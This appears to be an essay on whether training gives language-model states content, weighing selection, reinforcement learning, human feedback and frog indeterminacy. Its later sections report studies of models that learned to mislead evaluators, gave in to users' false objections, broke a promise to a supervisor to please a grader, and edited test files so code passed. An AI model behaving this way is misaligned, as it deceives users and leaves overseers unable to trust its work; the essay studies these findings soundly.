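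Researchers who study AI motivations also look for the items of selection inside the model. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses "cognitive pattern" to mean any computation in an AI that influences its actions. A pattern's influence is how much the actions depend on it, and patterns gain or lose influence through selection. By this definition, "grab whatever the trash detector picks out" could be an item of selection even if its parts were scattered over many units.

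*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models developers' training recipes as a population in which fitter recipes are more likely to have successors. Such a population comes closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions than a single training run does. However, selection among recipes would primarily give functions to features of the recipes, such as how strongly later training introduces new kinds of task. It would give a function to a particular state in a particular model only indirectly.

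Some historical theories don't depend on whether training is selection. Shea lists learning separately from evolution as a way to stabilise a function, so for Shea it is enough that feedback made the system more disposed to produce an outcome. Learning and selection are also more alike than the contrast between blind and directed change suggests. In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) use the mathematics of machine learning to analyse natural selection as a process by which a population gains information about its environment. This makes selection a kind of learning, but it doesn't follow that all learning is selection. A theory that relies on selection still needs evidence of competition within networks.

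### Circles that compete for survival

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, looked for such competition in networks that learn modular addition, the clock arithmetic mentioned earlier. A network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. It begins by turning each number into a vector, and in a trained network these vectors arrange the numbers in circles. The circle with frequency k puts the number t at the point

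(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)).

With p = 59 there are 29 circles, from k = 1 to k = 29, which differ only in the order of the numbers around them. The random starting vectors contain a faint trace of every circle, but after training all except three to five have shrunk almost to nothing.

A circle's signal measures how strongly the circle is present in the vectors. Ding and colleagues took ten sets of starting vectors and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the data. The correlation between a circle's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85. When they made a chosen circle's initial signal much stronger than the others', that circle almost always survived, and when they made it much weaker, the circle rarely did. Circles that grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps were also more likely to survive.

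A simple classifier that used each circle's early signal and growth could tell survivors from the rest with 83.8 per cent accuracy. If the classifier saw circles in their natural proportions, that is slightly worse than predicting that every circle would die, which would be right 86 per cent of the time because only four of the 29 survived. The experiment in which the team changed the signals is much better evidence.

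The competition depends on limited resources. When Ding and colleagues removed weight decay, all the circles survived and the network failed on new sums. As they increased the decay, fewer circles survived. Making the vectors longer, which gives the circles more room, let more survive. The circles also cooperate. A trained network could not do the task when the team kept only one of its circles. With two circles its loss was still high, but with three it fell nearly to zero. The circles' rise and fall closely followed a set of linear equations in which the growth of each circle depends on the current strength of the others.

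This fits Garson's standard better than anything in the tomato sorter, because the circles belong to a population and affect one another's survival. But "fitness" in this experiment mostly means a head start. A circle with frequency 7 does the arithmetic as well as one with frequency 12, and it may win only because of the random starting vectors. Biologists would attribute a result like that to chance. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* circles, since the network needs them to add, and selection *of* frequency 7. The surviving state therefore has the function of placing numbers so that the network can add them, but not of placing them in that particular order.

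Modular addition is also an unusually tidy case, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. We know in advance which circles are possible, but nobody has a list of the states that could have competed to represent the capital of Australia.

### Rewards for whole answers

In reinforcement learning, the model gives an answer and receives a reward R, a number that measures how good the answer was. The simplest policy gradient changes the weights θ by the rule

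θ → θ + η (R − b) ∇ log π(a|x),

where π(a|x) is the probability of answer a to prompt x, ∇ log π(a|x) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise that probability, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. An answer that earns more than the baseline becomes more probable, and one that earns less becomes less probable.

Reinforcement learning is more like natural selection than pre-training is, because the model samples varied answers by chance and the reward comes afterwards. In a population, a variant with frequency p and a small advantage s spreads at a rate of about sp(1 − p). In a model that has one adjustable score for each of two answers and gets a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second, a small update raises the probability p of the first answer by 2ηp²(1 − p)² on average, where η is the learning rate. Both processes slow down as p approaches 1,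 and neither can raise p if it is zero. The policy gradient depends more heavily on how common the answer already is. At p = 0.1 the population changes 36 per cent as fast as it does at p = 0.5, but the model changes only 13 per cent as fast.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes the effects of initialisation on reinforcement learning as rich-get-richer dynamics. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward is ever applied to. If a pre-trained model never gives answers that depend on a certain state, reinforcement learning can't reward that state, however useful it would have been.

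Reinforcement learning can also involve something like a population. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that run many instances of one model, carry the successful ones into the next round and drop the others, so each instance's own action determines whether it continues. But these instances start with identical weights and differ mainly in what they happen to do. Selecting among them has no lasting effect on the model unless training then changes the weights to make the successful actions more likely.

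In the tomato sorter, ordinary gradient descent corrected each weight based on what its own unit had done. A single reward for a whole answer is also less selective, because it strengthens everything that made the answer more probable, including parts that contributed nothing to its quality.

Suppose a model answers 100 mathematics problems and begins 20 of the answers by restating the question. Of those 20, 15 are correct, compared with 40 of the other 80. If developers train the next version to imitate only the correct answers, 15 of its 55 training examples contain restatements, a rise from 20 per cent to about 27 per cent. The rise would be the same if restating the question did nothing and merely tended to come with more careful working. The counts therefore show selection of restatement, but to find out whether there is selection for it, we would have to stop the model from restating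 questions, leave the rest of its method alone, and see whether it got fewer answers right.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines which training pressures make some traits more common in reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring those pressures, and tests it on several training set-ups. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that one such pressure comes from the variety of the training. In the model, reward-seeking (working out what will earn reward and doing that) can come to dominate even if it starts out very improbable, as long as the training is varied enough. This is probably because training strengthens a general strategy in every environment, but strengthens a specialised habit only in the environment it suits.

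The evidence on real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that the model's grader wanted one thing and some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect.

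The most useful part of this research for a theory of content is the attempt to separate the pressures on a trait. We can't tell a trait's function just from the fact that it became more common, but we might if we knew which pressure caused the increase.

### States that persist as by-products

Natural selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen. Haemoglobin also makes blood red, but the colour is a by-product with no function in circulation, even though it reliably accompanies something that has one. Some states in a trained network are probably by-products too.

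In subliminal learning, for example, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs on an unrelated task, such as writing lists of numbers, and also picks up one of the teacher's preferences. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related preferences spread too. The teachers in the experiment preferred red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion. When the teacher preferred crimson or vermilion, the student's probability of answering "red" eventually rose more than its probability of naming the teacher's own colour. Training rewarded the student only for matching the teacher's outputs, and preferring red did not help it do that. The preference presumably spread because it depends on weights that training changed to improve the match.

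On a selected-effects theory, a state that grew only in this way does not have the function of tracking anything, so it has no content. Probes and interventions would not reveal this, because they don't show why the state is there.

By-products can acquire functions later in training. Suppose a unit has an outgoing weight of zero, but its activity correlates with the errors that the network still makes. The next update changes that weight by η times the average product of the error and the unit's activity. This is not zero, so the network begins to use the unit. If this reduces the loss, later steps will strengthen the unit because of what it does.

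### Tracing a state back to its training data

The tomato table records how much each example changed each weight. In principle, we could keep the same record for a whole training run and add up the entries for one internal state to find which data strengthened it. This would take an enormous amount of storage for a large model, so researchers use approximations. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate how a trained model would differ if one training example had counted more or less during training. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They traced the models' outputs to training examples, but the same mathematics applies to any measurable quantity inside a model, including the strength of a state.

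This kind of estimate can misrepresent a state's training history. If 10,000 documents name the capital of Australia, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each is estimated to have very little influence, even though together they may be the reason the state exists. It would be better to estimate the whole group's influence, or to add up the changes at saved points in the training run.

Finding the data that strengthened a state is also not enough, because data can strengthen a by-product. We also need to go back to a saved version of the model, silence the state on those same examples and see whether the loss rises. If the loss doesn't change, the state is a by-product. Before the update in the tomato sorter, silencing unit A raises the loss from 0.34 to 0.52, while silencing unit B lowers it to 0.32. So A, unlike B, was already helping on the examples that strengthened it.

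Together, the two tests would be good evidence that training strengthened a state for what it did on certain examples. They would not show which property of the examples mattered when several properties coincided throughout training, as softness and ripeness did in all four tomatoes.

They could, however, help with Grindrod's worry that preference tuning is too small a change to matter. If a state about capitals got nearly all its strength from pre-training, and silencing it during tuning makes no difference to which answers the tuning favours, then tuning did not give it a new function. If tuning strengthened the state on questions about capitals, and did so because the state was favouring the true answers, Coelho Mollo and Millière have the kind of history they need. The test requires the training data and versions of the model from before and after the relevant stage. The developers of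 Olmo 3 have published the versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

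## Whether human feedback selects for truth or for approval

Preference tuning can strengthen a state for favouring true answers only if the feedback rewards truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière assume this in their example, where judges rank answers by accuracy alone. Real raters have false beliefs and limited time, and they sometimes prefer answers that agree with the user. Their feedback could strengthen a state simply for favouring answers they approve of.

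### Ten shared mistakes

Suppose raters judge a model's answers to 100 questions and approve an answer whenever it matches what they believe. They all share the same wrong belief about 10 of the questions and are right about the other 90. Two states influence the model's answers. T always favours the true answer, and B always favours the answer the raters believe. The raters approve T's answer on 90 questions and B's on all 100. If each approval raises a state's weight by one unit and each disapproval lowers it by one, T gains 80 units and B gains 100.

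| Questions the raters get wrong | T's approvals | B's approvals | T's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the first row, T still becomes much stronger through true answers that raters approved because they knew the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière could therefore say that T has the function of tracking those facts. B is different because the truth cannot explain its last ten approvals. The first row therefore shows that fallible raters reward a state about beliefs more, if the model has one, but not that they can only produce such states.

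Better-informed raters narrow B's lead but cannot reverse it, because B matches whatever they approve. With perfect raters, the two states earn equal approval, so the approvals give no reason to say that training favoured one over the other.

The outcome can change if training penalizes one state more than the other. Perhaps B needs everything that T needs, plus a way to predict where people go wrong, and weight decay takes 10 units off B's score for that extra machinery. With the first set of raters, B still scores higher than T, by 90 to 80. With the second set it scores lower, by 90 to 96, so better-informed raters would change which state survives. But on some subjects T could be the one that needs extra machinery, because pre-training on human text may already have given the model a state that follows popular opinion.

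A state that tracks raters' approval can earn more of it than a state that tracks truth only if the raters share mistakes. If three raters each make independent slips on 10 per cent of questions, a majority of them will be wrong on only 2.8 per cent, and no state can earn approval by predicting random slips. But adding raters doesn't help if they have all learned the same myth.

### Answers that look right

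The calculation assumes that raters already know what they believe about every question. In practice, they often have to work it out from the answer they are rating, so an answer can win approval by being convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two models of about seven billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and they did not know whether the model had undergone reinforcement learning.

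Two of the three training runs used reward models based on human judgements. The third run, on programming, had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated their human evaluators, who mostly ran a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
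|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements on the same task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the first model made up more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The second wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 per cent of the full set.

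Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became correct more often and misled evaluators far less. The training method could therefore select for accuracy when the reward was for accuracy.

These behavioural results also bear on content. The first three runs hardly increased the number of correct outputs, so it is hard to argue that they strengthened many states because those states made outputs correct. If a state was strengthened because it made bad arguments look consistent, its function would concern what persuades evaluators. But states that already tracked the passage or the program could have survived training with their old functions. A probe for flawed outputs did little better than chance on these models, which could mean either that no state tracked the flaws or that the probe missed a state that did. The correct answer to a question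 about a passage depends on the passage, so even a perfect reward on that task would mainly select for tracking text.

The experiment shows that approval and accuracy can diverge in ordinary training. But the models are now old and small, and each learned from one narrow reward, so the results don't establish how much the two diverge in current models.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user seems to believe, even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward will increase it. In the idealised form of RLHF that they analyse, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x after training is proportional to

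π₀(y|x) e^(k r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the model before training, r is the reward and k measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 30 per cent of the time, and k is 1. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, training raises the rate of agreement to 54 per cent. If corrections score one point more, it falls to 14 per cent. When the push is weak, the direction depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward.

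Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour true answers or agreeable ones. They took factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken suggestion or objection, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 per cent. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers to choose from. On the other prompts, the same procedure made sycophancy rarer.

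A rater who prefers a false but agreeable answer probably either shares the user's mistake, as in the first calculation, or knows better but likes the answer because it is supportive. The second case is a problem for the view, defended in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, that fine-tuned states represent human beliefs. A rater who rewards support may approve opposite answers about the same claim, depending on whether the user thinks it is true or false. A state reinforced by these approvals would track what the user has just said, rather than the facts or what people generally believe.

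Sycophancy in a finished model does not show that preference tuning caused it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning, as they were at the end. Preference tuning increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

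Preference tuning can also make the same model more deferential to users in some cases and less in others. It raised the rate at which Tülu 3 agreed with users' opinions from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent. But when users objected to its correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, the rate at which it gave in fell from 50.9 to 45.1 per cent. This is roughly what we would expect if raters reward accuracy on questions with a definite answer and agreement on other questions, though we can't tell from the scores alone whether this was the cause.

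Human approval may also have influenced the model before preference tuning began. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the data for supervised fine-tuning came from more advanced models, which had already been through preference tuning. The approval of people who never saw any of the new model's answers could therefore have strengthened a state in that model.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. A count of changed answers does not separate the two. The paper measures firmness by the gap log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer). The gap is 2.9 if a model gives its own answer a probability of 90 per cent and the suggested one 5 per cent, and 0.5 if it gives them 50 and 30 per cent. A suggestion that reduces the gap by 2 changes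 the second answer but not the first, although it has the same influence on both.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. Even base models gave more weight to an answer from a professor than to the same answer from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". This deference is compatible with tracking the truth, because a professor's answer is evidence, and a state that didn't reflect it would often be less accurate.

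The models' behaviour after they had answered is harder to explain as a response to evidence. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held loosely and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they held most firmly. When the user named a wrong alternative, released models switched to it in 61 to 100 per cent of cases, and most switched nearly as readily from firm answers as from loose ones. One of them, Qwen2.5 Instruct, gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so training need not have this effect. Preference tuning does not always make the effect worse, either. It reduced the rate at which Tülu 3 dropped its answers, while the rate for OLMo 2 rose at every stage.

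This shows that most of these models learned in training to comply with objections, but it doesn't show what the states behind their first answers represent. Similarly, a witness who changes a statement under pressure may still remember what happened, or may now remember it differently.

### Models that follow the grader

Much recent reinforcement learning uses an automatic grader instead of a human rater. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the experiment mentioned earlier, in which later versions of a model sided more with the grader. Such tests are difficult because a model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever earns reward will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

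To separate what a grader rewards from what a company's leaders want, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who insist on honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders insisted on finishing the task by any means. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could not finish without a certain editing tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

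They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. The grader's influence on neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, also grew during the run, while the relative influence of users, company leaders and an invented European law changed much less.

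Højmark and colleagues' evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run. They also had to adjust the documents and the fine-tuning many times before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on another model could simply mean that fine-tuning on the documents had failed.

In the terms of the first calculation, the late version of o3 seems to rely on something like state B. It adapts its behaviour to what the grader will approve, and further training appears to have strengthened this tendency. But this result concerns how the model uses its information, so it doesn't show that the model's states about code are really about the grader. A student who cares only about marks still has to learn some chemistry to pass a chemistry exam. Likewise, a model usually has to keep track of what its program does to get the program to pass.

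The test assumes that the model has one state for what the grader rewards and another for what the company's leaders want. Because the documents were invented, they made those states wrong if the states are about the actual grader and leaders, but right if the states are only about what documents say.

### Rewards that a program checks

Developers can avoid raters by running the model's code or sending its proofs to a proof checker. Selection then no longer depends on the raters' beliefs, and one might hope that it depends only on the facts.

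Formal proofs come closest to fulfilling that hope. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and the axioms by fixed rules. Unless the checker has a bug, it accepts exactly the valid proofs, so a state that tracks validity and a state that tracks acceptance will lead to the same rewards. A proof's validity explains its acceptance, whatever anyone thinks of the theorem, so validity is a good candidate for what the state has the function of tracking.

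Whether training with a proof checker gives the model a function about the world depends partly on one's view of mathematics. The model's internal state tracks something outside language if arithmetic describes numbers, but not if proofs are only permitted arrangements of symbols. On either view, the training gives the model no function concerning non-mathematical things such as coconuts or capital cities. The checker also can't verify that a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

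For code, reward is a less reliable sign of correctness, because developers usually test a program on a limited set of examples. Suppose a model is trained to write programs that sort lists, and no list in the tests contains the same number twice. A program that drops repeated numbers but otherwise sorts correctly will pass. If many programs earn their reward this way, training will strengthen states that track what these tests accept. If the tests change often and cover the difficult cases, correctness will more often be the best explanation of a program's success.

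The link between reward and correctness can disappear completely. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained with rewards for passing tests. Both had learned to edit the files containing the tests. Training could therefore strengthen an internal state for helping with these edits rather than for helping to write correct programs. On one matter of coding style, swapping the grader's preference with another party's had an average effect of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that edited tests. In Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 points to 15.

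Shapira and colleagues treat a bias in this kind of reward as a mistake in specifying the check, since a correct check would distinguish good outputs from bad ones. That reasonably describes the developers' mistake, but it doesn't change what training selected. On Shea's theory, learning and design can each give a system a task function. A model that edits its tests could have both the function of writing correct programs, because its developers designed it to, and the function of making tests pass, because training stabilised that outcome. Explaining its success at each would then require assigning different contents to its states.

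An automatic check can also concern ordinary facts about the world. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's rainfall in Canberra, and a program rewards it according to the reading of a rain gauge. If the gauge leaks, training may favour forecasts of its faulty readings, but the model's history of success and failure still depends directly on the weather rather than on a rater's beliefs about it. For content, what the check responds to matters much more than whether a person or a program carries it out.

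A model trained on checked rewards can also change in ways that have no obvious connection to what the check measures. In Yang and colleagues' study, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 percentage points, in the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers release only the prompts and rewards for such stages, so Yang and colleagues could not look for the cause in the answers. Training may have rewarded agreement indirectly, or the agreement may have been a by-product.

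### What truth directions track

Some researchers look for the difference between truth and approval inside the model. They record its activation vector at the end of each of a set of true and false statements, then look for a "truth direction", along which the vectors for true statements lie further than those for false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tests whether such a direction holds across tasks by measuring the angle between directions found on different tasks and checking whether a probe trained on one task works on another.

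A probe might succeed by picking up on wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by training a classifier on only the words of statements about cities, including negated ones. The classifier was right half the time, which is chance, on negated statements about Spanish–English translations. Truth probes on the activations of two Llama 2 models scored 0.96 and 0.99 in the same test, so they must be using something the models add to the wording.

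Truth directions also seem to stay correlated with truth after further training. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect language models, found a truth direction in one model before any fine-tuning and applied it unchanged to 15 models. A randomly chosen true statement had a 94 to 100 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen false one.

These tests provide little evidence about whether the direction tracks truth or what people would say, because their questions are like the 90 in the first calculation on which T and B agree. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, acknowledges that the probes may measure something other than truth, because models learn mostly by imitating human text.

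*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to separating truth from what people believe. It describes a second probe, which distinguishes statements that people in a past era believed from those they would have thought false. This probe's direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so a statement's position along one is almost no guide to its position along the other. This is evidence against the idea that the truth direction marks whatever some group of people believes. The direction could still mark what people believe today, which agrees with the truth much more often. The paper also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

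Another way to separate truth from approval is to probe a model's internal states before and after a user disagrees with it. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers to short factual questions, then applied the same probe, unchanged, after the user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model settled on. If the model had still tracked the right answer while saying something more agreeable, we would expect the reading to stay the same.

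One explanation is that the state tracks truth and the user's reply caused an error, as poor light can cause someone to mistake a horse for a dog. Another is that it tracks which answer the model will commit to. Researchers would need to vary the quality of the user's evidence to decide between them. If the state tracks truth, it should move much further for a sound argument than for an objection with no argument, but if it tracks the model's commitment, it should move whenever the answer does, whatever the reason.

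### Selection by an imperfect signal

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that no signal is perfect. Animals learn through senses that often mislead them, and evolution rewards accuracy only roughly. On their view, representations have to be accurate enough, enough of the time. Selection may even favor a predator detector whose alarms are mostly false, since missing one predator could be fatal, and the detector is still about predators. Similarly, feedback that rewards truth on 90 questions and error on 10 can still leave a model with states about the facts.

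The first calculation supports this reply, because T gains considerable strength even from the worst raters. But the comparison with the senses is incomplete, because a model's answers change in response to what raters approve, whereas the bushes do not change in response to an animal's mistakes about where predators are. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of error, training can make that error more common.

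Pollination is a better comparison for human feedback. Many plants keep bees coming back by giving them nectar. Some orchids give no nectar and attract male wasps by looking and smelling like female wasps. In both cases, an insect's imperfect judgement selects which flowers reproduce. It selects for nectar when bees can taste the difference and go elsewhere, but for convincing imitation when wasps can't detect the deception before they pick up or deliver pollen.

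Feedback from raters can likewise select for truth when true answers are the easiest way to win approval, and for the appearance of truth when convincing false answers are easier. The reply therefore works only for some subjects. A rater can look up the capital of Australia in a few seconds, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. After the model was trained, they approved around two-thirds of its wrong answers.

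## Why one training history can fit several contents

When raters know the facts, the answers they approve are also the true ones, so their feedback gives no reason to say that training selected a state for tracking truth rather than approval. Philosophers call this problem indeterminacy: the facts that are supposed to fix a state's content fit several contents equally well. They debated it in animals, mostly frogs, long before language models existed.

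### Fly, food or dark speck

In the ponds where frogs evolved, most of the small, dark, moving things within reach of a frog's tongue were flies, and flies were food. When the firing of the frog's cells led to a meal, "small, dark, moving thing", "fly" and "food" were usually all true of what the frog had caught. But one description can be true and another false in unusual cases, such as when an experimenter moves something other than a fly past the frog and the cells fire.

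| Content of the firing | Black pellet | Dried-out fly on a thread | Pale, edible grub |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fly* | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| *Food* | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| *Small, dark, moving thing* | Right | Right | Wrong |

On Millikan's theory, the firing means *frog food*, because the frog's prey-catching system did what it was selected for only when there was food where the frog snapped. Critics point out that the frog also needed gravity, oxygen, a fly free of infection, and no crow nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Millikan can exclude gravity and oxygen, because on this theory a signal's content includes only conditions that normally vary with the signal. This less obviously excludes infection, which differs from one fly to the next.

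Neander prefers the content *small, dark, moving thing*. Nothing in a frog's visual system reacts to nutrients, so selection cannot have favoured the system for reacting to them. This content also fits a common principle in vision science, that a visual system represents a thing's visible surface before anything hidden. On Neander's account, a frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet, but a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, does make one when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

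Papineau doubts that there is a single right answer about what a state represents in animals without separate beliefs and desires, which may include frogs. Shea reports that Papineau has since taken up Neander's idea that a component's content depends only on what the component does by itself, not on what it achieves with the help of other components. This would narrow the options. Nicholas Agar combined the candidates into one content, *small, dark, moving food*, and Dennett saw no harm in leaving the question open.

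### Can selection tell the candidates apart?

Fodor thought the frog was a counterexample to teleosemantics. Suppose flies and small, dark, moving things always occur together. Snapping at one is then exactly as good for the frog as snapping at the other, so selection cannot favour either response. We could describe the function of the frog's cells as detecting either one. But if the content depends on which description we choose, it comes from us, and teleosemantics has not explained it in terms of natural facts.

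The usual reply draws on Sober's distinction between selection of a thing and selection for a property. Shea argues that catching prey helped frogs survive because the prey was nutritious, not because it was small and black.

This reply excludes properties that made no difference, but more than one property may have made a difference. Neander's example is a gene that alters the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The new shape increases oxygen uptake, so the antelope can climb to richer summer pasture, becomes healthier and has more offspring. Each of these effects helped the gene to spread. Similarly, the frog got fed by responding to dark specks, so both the response and the food help to explain why the cells are there, even if many dark specks were not flies. The causal chain therefore contains several candidates for the content, and Millikan and Neander choose different ones.

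Fodor later concentrated on properties that necessarily occur together, such as having three angles and having three sides. A teleosemanticist can answer that if two properties have the same causal powers, they are arguably one property, and our ideas of them differ only in their vehicles or in the simpler ideas that make them up. If the causal powers differ, as they do for having a heart and having a kidney, selection can favour a response to one but not the other, even if every animal with a heart also has a kidney.

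### What Shea's theory leaves open

Shea's theory excludes *small, dark thing* because the frog's task function is to catch something that feeds it, and neither size nor colour explains how the frog survived. It also excludes *something that promotes fitness*, which would only restate the fact that needs explaining. The content does not have to include the crow's absence, since causal explanations do not usually list every absent obstacle.

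Shea chooses between *fly* and *anything worth eating* by considering the frog's other mechanisms, which catch other prey. If the states in all the mechanisms meant *worth eating*, we could no longer explain how each one does its own job. Even if the frogs in one region had only ever eaten three species of fly, the content would not be a list of those species, because such a list makes a poor causal explanation.

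Some indeterminacy remains. *Fly* and *flying, nutritious object* explain the frog's success equally well, and it is unclear whether *fly* should cover other flying invertebrates. Shea uses the deliberately loose word "flyish". He thinks we shouldn't expect much more precision, because the frog's mechanism is simple and our words draw distinctions that make no difference to it.

A state's content can become more definite when a system uses the state for more purposes. People and many animals have a rough sense of number that lets them pick the larger of two collections without counting. The states of this sense correlate with the total surface area of the objects as well as with their number. But people and animals use it to compare many kinds of collection, and only number explains their success with all of them. If a simpler creature used a similar mechanism only to follow the larger of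 two shoals, its states might represent something narrower, such as how many members of its own species are present.

The other parts of a system can also limit what a state could mean. Shea describes a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex that judges coloured, moving dots on a screen, sometimes by colour and sometimes by direction. One state might mean either that most of the dots are red or that most of the colour on the screen is red. Another state, which registers the current task, might mean that the reward depends on the colour of most dots or on the predominant colour. Only two of the four combinations explain the choices well, because both states have to concern either dots or the amount of colour. In a network with many interacting parts, this requirement could exclude many combinations and still leave more than one.

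### Two targets with the same gradient

The frog's problem has an exact form in a neural network. Suppose the designers want a network to detect a property F, but every training input that has F also has another property G, and every input without F is also without G. Let F(x) be 1 if input x has the property and 0 if not, and likewise for G(x). For training inputs x₁ to xₙ, then, F(xᵢ) = G(xᵢ) in every case. If N(x; θ) is the network's output with weights θ, and ℓ is the penalty for an output that differs from its label, the loss is

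L_F(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(N(xᵢ; θ), F(xᵢ)).

Designers who wanted the network to detect G would put G(xᵢ) in place of F(xᵢ). Since these are the same number for every training input, L_F(θ) = L_G(θ) whatever the weights are. Two functions that are equal everywhere have the same gradient everywhere, so

∇L_F(θ) = ∇L_G(θ).

The terms match one by one, so the same holds for any batch of inputs. If both teams of designers start with the same weights and use the same batches in the same order, every update will be the same and they will end up with the same network. The two teams will want opposite outputs for a new input that has F but not G, but their networks will give the same output. The argument also applies to reinforcement learning, as long as pursuing either goal would earn the same reward in every training situation.

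The derivation limits what we can learn from the weights, but on a historical theory the source of the labels can also matter. Suppose that the red tomatoes used to train the two tomato sorters were exactly the ripe ones. The taster and the trainer with the colour chart would then give identical labels and produce identical machines. On Shea's theory, the machines' units could still differ in meaning, because the taster, unlike the trainer with the chart, would have labelled a red but unripe tomato differently from a ripe one. The source of the labels only helps, however, if the labelling depended on one property and not the other.

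### A coin that was always on the right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the best-known case of a network that learned the wrong one of two coinciding goals. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only points available. A program generates new levels, so the agent (the network that controls the character) cannot succeed by memorising a route. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

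Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place that the character could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue something other than what had earned the reward.

An agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one by accident, so a success rate means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later version of the experiment, in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the relocated coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

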